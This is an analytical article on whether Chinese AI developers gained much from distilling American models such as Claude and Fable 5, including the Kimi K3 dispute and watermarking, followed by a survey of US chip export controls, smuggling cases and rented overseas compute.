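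Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, object most to the effect on America's allies, whose businesses and governments lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. Since Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, an order meant to keep American capability from foreign rivals could send customers to those rivals.

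The directive would also have been poorly suited to preventing distillation. A licence rule for foreigners works only if the developer knows which customers are foreign, and transfer stations exist to conceal that. Anthropic could obey the order only by cutting off its American customers as well.

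## How much Chinese models owe to American outputs

We can't tell how much Chinese companies gained from American outputs by counting false accounts, because thousands of accounts could have yielded little and a few well-chosen answers could have helped a great deal. To measure the gain, we would have to know how good their models would be today if they had never trained on those outputs.

Estimates differ widely. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls distillation useful but not "a crucial factor" in what Chinese developers achieve in post-training. Beren Millidge, of the AI company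 Zyphra, thinks cutting off Chinese developers' access to American outputs wouldn't hurt them much.

Neither man is neutral. Lambert is a prominent supporter of open models, and Millidge says Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs. But both have done this kind of training themselves, and they explain how they reached their view. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but the reason they give is the size of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort rather than results.

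### Where teacher outputs enter training

Developers mostly use a teacher model's answers early in post-training or in the stage just before it, mid-training. The answers give the student model a rough first version of a skill, which reinforcement learning then improves.

Reinforcement learning trains a model mainly on its own attempts, making the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A solution written by Claude may include steps the model would almost never take, so it gives little guidance on which of the model's own tendencies to strengthen. Millidge says that mixing in such solutions makes this training worse. Generating the attempts also takes more computing than any other part of reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, and a developer can't get them from someone else's model. As developers do more reinforcement learning, imitation accounts for less of the final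 result.

A small contribution can still be decisive if later stages depend on it. When every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are the same and the student learns nothing. Suppose a student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and tries each problem 64 times. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, its chance of solving a problem at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴

That is about 6% when *p* is 0.001, and about 96% if imitating a teacher raises *p* to 0.05. A modest set of examples could therefore make a nearly useless training run productive.

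Millidge accepts that student models need some early success but says developers can get it without a teacher. They can have the model generate many answers, fine-tune it on the correct ones, and repeat, although this takes more compute. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. That version learned less efficiently and behaved slightly oddly, but it learned to reason. Microsoft recently tried to do the same, although Millidge doubts that it removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its web data. There is similar doubt about R1's base model, V3, because the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using the outputs of American models to train it.

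In Millidge's experience, the harder problems in reinforcement learning are creating varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, finding reliable ways to check answers, and building software that keeps training stable. A collection of Claude's answers doesn't solve any of these.

One possible objection to this argument is Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, since a grader takes part in reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that the grading mattered much, because grades from a model are unreliable, the strongest models cost too much to use this way, and DeepSeek's usage was very small. He guesses that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or getting an internal grader started.

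Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has almost no ability. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese company could collect problems, get a leading model's solutions and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. It would still have a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning to do. The benefit of imitating a particular model also fades as other models learn the same skill. In February, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was worth imitating because it was unusually good at working as an agent, but he expected that to be less true within months.

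The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Researchers on Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project, have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works best. If that is true of Chinese companies too, losing access to the newest Claude would set them back less than its test scores suggest. But these are fairly small research projects, and Lambert suspects that Chinese developers have become good at learning from American models.

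### How much data the accusations imply

Anthropic's February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax add up to 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumed each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies may have collected 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

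The result depends almost entirely on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, the total falls to 16.4 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3 used.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
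| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

Long exchanges are plausible, because the companies mainly wanted coding and agent work. But an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. In a session of 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the exchanges contain 210,000 tokens in total, or 10,500 each on average, but only 20,000 are new. If Lambert's range counts the model's input as well as its output, the useful data could be about a tenth of his total.

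Taken literally, the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests an average closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. But the phrase is too vague to establish the average, since 400 billion tokens are also "billions".

DeepSeek's total is small on any of these assumptions, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. But a few billion tokens can greatly improve a weaker model. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. Those smaller models started out far weaker than R1, and a developer that already has a strong reasoning model would probably gain much less from the same amount of data.

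Anthropic's figures include only the Claude traffic it detected, so the real totals could be much larger. Lambert says the figures cover only a small part of the data that developers generate with models hosted by American companies. Some of that use is harmless, such as tidying up existing text.

The token count also helps assess the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. 3.75 billion tokens would cost about $56,000 at $15 per million, the price Moonshot now charges for output from its Kimi K3 model. That would add 1% to DeepSeek's figure. But the data may be worth far more than the fee. If DeepSeek had paid experts $50 per answer for 150,000 worked answers, it would have spent $7.5 million, more than the quoted cost of training the model. The complaint is therefore reasonable if DeepSeek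 would otherwise have needed human experts, but much weaker if it could have generated similar data with its own models.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the gain

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. It considered three ways to do so: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader:

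remaining gap = 10 × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

Epoch AI doesn't expect followers to invent better methods faster than the leaders. A shortage of compute pushes followers to try risky ideas, and DeepSeek has developed important techniques. But the leaders can run more experiments, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

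Copying methods helps followers, but leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. Copying also takes time, because a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving.

Epoch AI finds training on the leaders' outputs the most convincing of the three explanations. Its clearest evidence is that DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives each model's score on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Size is the number of weights the model uses for each token.

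| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. The compute savings also varied by test. Epoch AI found that distillation required several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, but roughly hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. A company could therefore use distillation to do well on one test with far less compute, but the resulting model might not be good at everything.

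There is less evidence about broader ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5's to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. The small models often do much worse on tests of factual knowledge, though. From this mismatched evidence, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold.

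If training on American outputs makes Chinese developers three times as efficient and American developers gain nothing similar, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. A fivefold gain would shrink it to twofold. But American developers also train on outputs from their own large models, including some they never release. If that doubled their efficiency, a threefold gain for Chinese developers would leave a 6.7-fold gap.

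A threefold gain would be a serious advantage, roughly what a developer might hope to get from a new generation of its own methods. But Chinese companies would still have a large shortfall to make up in other ways, which makes it hard to call distillation the core of their work. The estimate may also be too high for the companies Washington worries about most. Much of the evidence comes from small models learning from much better ones, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek train very large models that are already close to the American ones.

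### Dates and the Kimi K3 dispute

The original R1 could not have learned from most of the models the agencies list as DeepSeek's teachers, because those models did not exist yet. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) dates Claude Sonnet 4, for example, to 14 May 2025, four months after R1.

The agencies say DeepSeek sought reasoning abilities, but none of the older models on the list is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 is also missing, though it was available before R1 and Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek may well have used o1, but the list doesn't support the claim that R1's most important advance came from American outputs.

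The argument over timing grew much more intense when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models it tested. On one coding leaderboard, K3 beat both Fable 5 and Sol.

Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials made similar accusations, and Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's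 models.

Researchers quickly objected that US officials had published no evidence for their accusation against Moonshot, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (South China Morning Post, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response on K3. The denial is hard to believe, since Chinese researchers have published papers about distilling American models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

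Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot replied that this was too little time to train such a model, according to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the company released the model on 9 June, switched it off for all users on 12 June because of the government's export order, and restored it on 1 July. Fable 5 was therefore available for only about 18 of the 37 days.

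Moonshot's training process makes it even less likely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3. After pre-training, the company fine-tuned K3, used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, and then distilled those into a single model, according to a set of research notes on Hugging Face, also titled *Kimi K3*. genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, adds that Moonshot built all nine specialists itself and created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computer environments where a model practises or takes tests. If Moonshot had used Fable's answers in the initial fine-tuning, it would have had to complete all the later steps in a few weeks. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

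The dates don't rule out a smaller use of Fable, such as filtering data or correcting particular faults near the end of training. Collecting answers can also be quick, as MiniMax's overnight switch to a new Claude model suggests. The agencies could be right that Moonshot gathered a lot of Fable data but wrong about how much the data improved K3.

Some requests to Fable may have been for benchmarking rather than training. Moonshot's launch post compares K3 with Fable 5 on many tests, including its own coding benchmark, and says a third party ran Fable on at least some of them. Someone was therefore giving Fable long coding tasks on a large scale before K3's launch, which could look much like distillation in Anthropic's logs. Moonshot could also have kept Fable's answers and trained on them, but only Moonshot's records would show whether it did.

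Some of those answers didn't come from Fable. Moonshot reports that Fable "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one coding test. Anthropic says that when its safety software blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Older Claude models are a more plausible source of training data for K3 than Fable 5 is, and the argument about 37 days doesn't apply to them. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude months before Fable 5 came out, and the agencies' list for the company includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

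Lambert goes further in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, saying the model is so good that distillation must have contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". The Information reported that the head of Arena, which runs the coding leaderboard, drew a similar conclusion. This reasoning is weak, because one can't tell from a model's quality what its developer trained it on. Lambert had also visited Moonshot and was very impressed with its staff.

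K3's design is better evidence of original work. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as Kimi K2 did. It credits two new ways of moving information through the network, a more selective use of the model's weights, and "refined training and data recipes". Claude's answers could have been part of the data recipe, though not the source of the network design, and Moonshot doesn't separate the gains from each. Moonshot didn't disclose where the data came from in its launch post. It later released K3's weights and code but not its training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

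### Claude's name, watermarks and students that beat their teachers

Chinese models sometimes tell users that they are Claude. Lambert thinks a model trained to predict Claude's text also picks up phrases Claude often uses, including its name, and that this happens when developers have extracted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. The mistaken identity is therefore a fair sign that the training data included Claude's text, but it doesn't show how much text there was or how much it helped. The text could also have come from a public dataset or the open web.

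Researchers have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse and drawn family trees from the results. Epoch AI says one such tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and it has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. Models may also resemble each other because their developers use similar data.

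A watermark would be harder to explain away. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that uses a secret key to choose between equally suitable words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage. Anthropic announced on 14 August that it would watermark text from future models first and from older ones over the following months, so any "watermark" that people reported in K3 in July must have been something else, such as a characteristic phrase.

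Even the new watermark will have limits as evidence of distillation. Code allows fewer choices between words, so the watermark is weakest in the material that Chinese companies allegedly wanted most. It also does not identify which customer received the text. Its influence on a student model trained on many sources is harder to detect than the watermark in Claude's own writing.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models across ten hacking scenarios, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly learned from. Some of the scenarios were based on security flaws that Lebovic's team had found and not made public, so GLM 5.1's developers could hardly have trained for them. The result also counts against the official account, given in an April White House memo, that distilled models "do not replicate the full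 performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests.

This result means that imitation can't explain all of GLM 5.1's hacking ability. Zhipu may still have used Claude's outputs, since a student model can copy a skill and then improve it through reinforcement learning. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus model, which he attributes partly to good distillation from Opus. Lebovic also covers only one field, and newer American models still beat GLM 5.1.

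British and American government testers found that K3 was much worse at hacking than other leading models, Axios reported. A model trained on Fable's outputs might well have this weakness, because Anthropic's safety software blocks many hacking requests. But a model whose developer had focused on other skills might have it too.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Records of K3's training data would help most with the narrow dispute over whether Fable's answers went into K3. Moonshot could let an independent auditor check which models' outputs it used, when it collected them and at which stage it trained on them. The U.S. government could let the same auditor see the information behind Kratsios's statement. Together, this evidence could settle that question, but it would not show how good K3 would have been without Fable's answers.

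A controlled experiment could measure how much a model gains from American outputs. A developer would train one copy of a base model on answers from an American model, a second copy on answers from an open-weight model, and a third on neither. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning, and the developer would record how much compute each needed to reach the same scores on a wide range of tests. If the third copy needed three times as much compute as the first, the gain from the American answers would be threefold.

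The copy taught by an open-weight model matters most for policy, because a Chinese company that lost access to Claude could still use its own earlier models or another company's open ones as teachers. American outputs therefore contribute only their advantage over the best substitute. If the copy taught by the open model needed only 20% more compute to match the one taught by Claude, blocking Claude would achieve little, even if distillation in general helped a great deal.

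DeepSeek's experiment with R1 covered only part of this, and university teams can't afford to run it at the size of K3. The largest developers could, but they have little reason to publish the result. A smaller version on an open model such as Olmo would still be informative, especially if the developers repeated it at several sizes to see whether the gain grew or shrank with model size.

The remaining test is to cut off access. The accused companies should then fall further behind within about one generation of models if the agencies are right, especially in skills their models had not yet learned, but should barely slow down if Millidge is right. The June suspension of Fable 5 did not test this, because it lasted only 19 days and left other Claude models available. Even a long and effective cutoff would need careful interpretation, since companies could use stored data for a while and their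 supply of chips might change at the same time. The clearest evidence would come from comparing a company that lost access with a similar one that kept it, but this is difficult to arrange while companies can use transfer stations to replace closed accounts.

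## Chip sales, smuggling and rented computing power

A developer that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. Chips are the hardest part of AI capability to copy because each one must be manufactured, and very few factories can make the best ones. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a House hearing in April that compute was "the single most important input" to winning the AI race, according to *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026).

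Chinese developers can buy foreign chips under licence, get them from smugglers, or rent machines in other countries. How much they need these routes depends on what chips Chinese factories can make.

### China's own chip supply

An AI processor combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. China struggles to make either. In its April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites an estimate by U.S. officials that Huawei could produce at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly as good as Nvidia's 2022 H100.

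The committee also relies on figures from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips come off the production line working, against 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The institute calculates that the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced logic chips, adjusted for quality, and 170 to 180 times after accounting for defective chips. The second range is too precise, since those success rates could give anything from about 105 to about 610 times. Even the low end is an enormous gap, but it measures manufacturing capacity, including Taiwan's, rather than the computing power each country has in use.

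Some of Huawei's output relies on foreign-made parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced nearly three million parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that diverted them to Huawei. According to the institute, all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips have found stockpiled foreign components. Huawei can use these parts only until the stockpile runs out.

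Chinese chip factories depend on foreign machines. China spent $38 billion on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers in 2024. It accounted for 70% of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines that year, up from 26% in 2022. These machines are an older type of chip printer that Washington restricts only for some Chinese factories. Once a machine is in China, inspectors can wait months for permission to visit it. The committee wants a countrywide ban on key tools and wants to stop foreign engineers from servicing those already in advanced Chinese factories. Such controls would affect China's chip supply over several years, whereas a ban on finished chips can cause a shortage within months.

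### The rules since 2022

The October 2022 controls covered Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China that fell just inside the limits, but the U.S. government restricted that too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock, but let sales resume a few months later.

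Since January 2026, companies have been able to apply to sell China much better chips than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a limit of 21,000 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and a separate limit on memory speed. TPP is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is below the limit. The newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above it.

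Besides the cap on volume, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The easier review applies only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, officials still start from a presumption of refusal. This gave Chinese companies a reason to rent from foreign data centres, which did not face that presumption.

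The November 2026 rule on remote access limits such rentals. It applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Officials will review licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would matter to a data centre that plans to expand, but less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

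The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model.

Congress may still put limits on renting computing power into law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The November rule works indirectly, through the supply and use of the chips, and a later administration could withdraw it. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that senators are considering other bills that would let Congress review chip licences for China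 and make the department track exported chips.

### Approved sales and actual deliveries

On 19 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish licence information for Nvidia and AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government had approved those sales in six months. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

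Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries "negligible". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each licensed company could have up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Hong Kong counts as China under American export rules but not under Beijing's import limits, which may be why so many chips ended up there.

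The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In one smuggling case, prosecutors valued 750 servers at $170 million, or about $28,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, the stockpile would have cost almost $17 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were only $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne, enough for about 86,000 chips at the same price. Nvidia may have recorded the other chips as sales elsewhere, or may not have recorded them as sales yet. If it did neither, the two unnamed people who gave the 600,000 figure were probably wrong.

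The licences are therefore a poor measure of how much compute China has gained so far, but they show how much Washington was willing to sell. The chips in Hong Kong could cross the border quickly if Beijing changed its mind.

### Smuggled chips

The House Select Committee lists six smuggling cases from 2025 and early 2026. In one, Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say the defendants exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Warehouse workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. One defendant pleaded guilty. In another case, four people allegedly used a Florida property company as a front to send Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand.

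In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. They allegedly used dummy servers and forged documents to fool auditors. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, said it would be the largest export control violation in American history. At the price in the other server case, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers with 88,000 chips. These are still allegations, and the estimate would be too high if the $2.5 billion included servers that held more expensive chips or never reached China.

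Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover, and some involve chips that never left the United States. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in total during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is so wide that smuggling could be a minor source of chips or one as large as Huawei.

Investigators rarely learn which model a smuggled chip helped to train, but DeepSeek is a partial exception. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import. A senior Trump administration official later told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would try to remove signs of which chips it had used. This account supports the report, but the government did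 not publish its evidence.

### Rented machines

Before November, a Chinese company could often use a chip in Malaysia without breaking any American rule, even if it could not have bought that chip. In April, the House Select Committee called restrictions on such access "non-existent". The November rule takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

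The best-documented arrangement is ByteDance's. The select committee cites a report that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of over $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously owned only about $100 million of hardware. Measured by TPP, the B200s equal about 82,000 H200s and are more than 100 times the new threshold. Alibaba has also reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres.

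Rental can also provide cover for smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent elsewhere. Tang reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same month, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

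The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), hints at the dispute by crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The table compares the main quantities in H200 equivalents. It converts B200s by TPP, counts each Huawei chip as one H200 (which is generous, since the H200 has better memory), and divides by $28,000 per chip where only a dollar value is available.

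| Source of compute | Reported quantity | Approximate H200 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production, 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | At most 200,000 |
| American licences over six months | Nearly 900,000 chips | 900,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 86,000 |
| Smuggling during 2024, CNAS's middle estimate | 140,000 chips | 140,000 |
| Super Micro smuggling case | $2.5 billion of servers | 88,000 |
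| ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 |

These rows can't be added together because they cover different periods and the smuggling figures may overlap. They also leave out the chips Chinese companies bought legally before the controls tightened, so they don't show each source's share of China's total. But one company's rented chips in one country come to about 40% of the most Huawei could make in 2025. That makes the House committee's concern about rental understandable, and suggests that the November rule could matter more than another smuggling prosecution if officials enforce it.

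### Evidence that controls cause a shortage

Chinese developers say they lack compute, and DeepSeek's founder has told investors the same in private. Server prices support this claim. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is about four times the server price in the American smuggling case.

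American controls can't explain the whole increase, since Washington was licensing H200s for most of that year and Beijing was holding them back. Demand for AI was also growing quickly. Blackwell chips are a better test of the American controls, because Washington still bans their sale to China. Servers with those chips cost over 20 million yuan, more than three times as much as the H200 servers, though a B200 has only about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. The newer chip's other improvements may explain the difference, but prices this high mean Chinese companies can't get as many as they want.

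Chinese technology companies are also spending heavily on weaker chips. Three of the largest, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, have together ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules, according to AsiaOne. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price. They suggest that the limits are forcing companies to accept second-best hardware, but also that companies can still buy a very large amount of computing power within those limits, although a card good enough for running models may be a poor choice for training them.

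A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily produce an equally large gap between models. Rosen cites an April 2026 Stanford University study that found Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. A percentage lead on a test score is a poor measure of usefulness, and the lead has varied during the year. But with a gap this small, supporters of the controls can't cite the chip shortage alone as proof that the controls have held back Chinese models. They would need to show that those models would have been much better with more chips, which is likely given how developers use compute, but hard to measure.

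### Evidence that controls speed up self-reliance

Critics say the shortage has pushed China to make its own chips and need fewer of them. The domestic share of the equipment Chinese factories buy rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Chinese reports that the House committee cites. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much HBM as China in 2025, and expected the ratio to fall to 70 in 2026, mostly because China started with almost no production. The institute thinks China's 2026 HBM output would be enough for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together would match 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

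James thinks American sales came too late because Chinese chips had already captured the home market. The large Nvidia orders make that doubtful, at least for the biggest internet companies. Chinese officials seem to want both kinds of chip. In July they told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running models. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If Beijing follows that plan, selling chips to China won't persuade it to stop making its own, and withholding them will mainly make the transition to Chinese chips harder.

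The critics also point to efficiency research. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models, running them cheaply and fine-tuning them by changing only a few weights. As with the study's figures on open models, ChatGPT's launch could explain part of the shift, since it gave researchers everywhere a reason to study the cost of running language models.

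DeepSeek, the usual example of progress under pressure, trained V3 and R1 on H800s. These chips could calculate as fast as the H100 but had slower connections between them, a weakness that DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overcome. Their success is good evidence that a restriction can encourage a clever workaround. Because the first export controls had failed to cover the H800, it is poor evidence of what a tight ban would do. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American developers with far more chips could use them too.

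Export controls can both leave Chinese developers short of compute now and give Chinese chipmakers more customers later. So far, the evidence for the shortage is much stronger than the evidence that the controls increased Chinese chip production, because Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before 2022 and has since rejected chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### Whether model access can replace chips

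American model outputs can replace some of the compute a developer would otherwise spend on research, but the developer still needs enough compute for training. Suppose a Chinese developer needs 100 units of compute for experiments and 100 for training, and Claude's answers would cut the compute needed for experiments by 60 units. A company with 200 units can build the model without Claude. A company with 140 can build it only with Claude's help, so the answers substitute for 60 units of compute. A company with 80 can't build it even with Claude's help.

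Training on the answers themselves is cheap. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. For a model like R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, 100 billion tokens of Claude's text would need

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² calculations

That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train R1. About 650 H200s could do it in a day at 40% of their top speed. Almost all the compute goes into creating a good base model and into reinforcement learning. A company can avoid training a base model by downloading an open-weight one, but reinforcement learning on a large model still takes many chips.

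In reinforcement learning, having more chips makes another model's outputs more useful, and vice versa. A few good examples from Claude can make a model's attempts at hard problems productive, and a company with more chips can then make more attempts. The same answers are therefore more useful to ByteDance, with its 36,000 rented B200s, than to a start-up with a few hundred.

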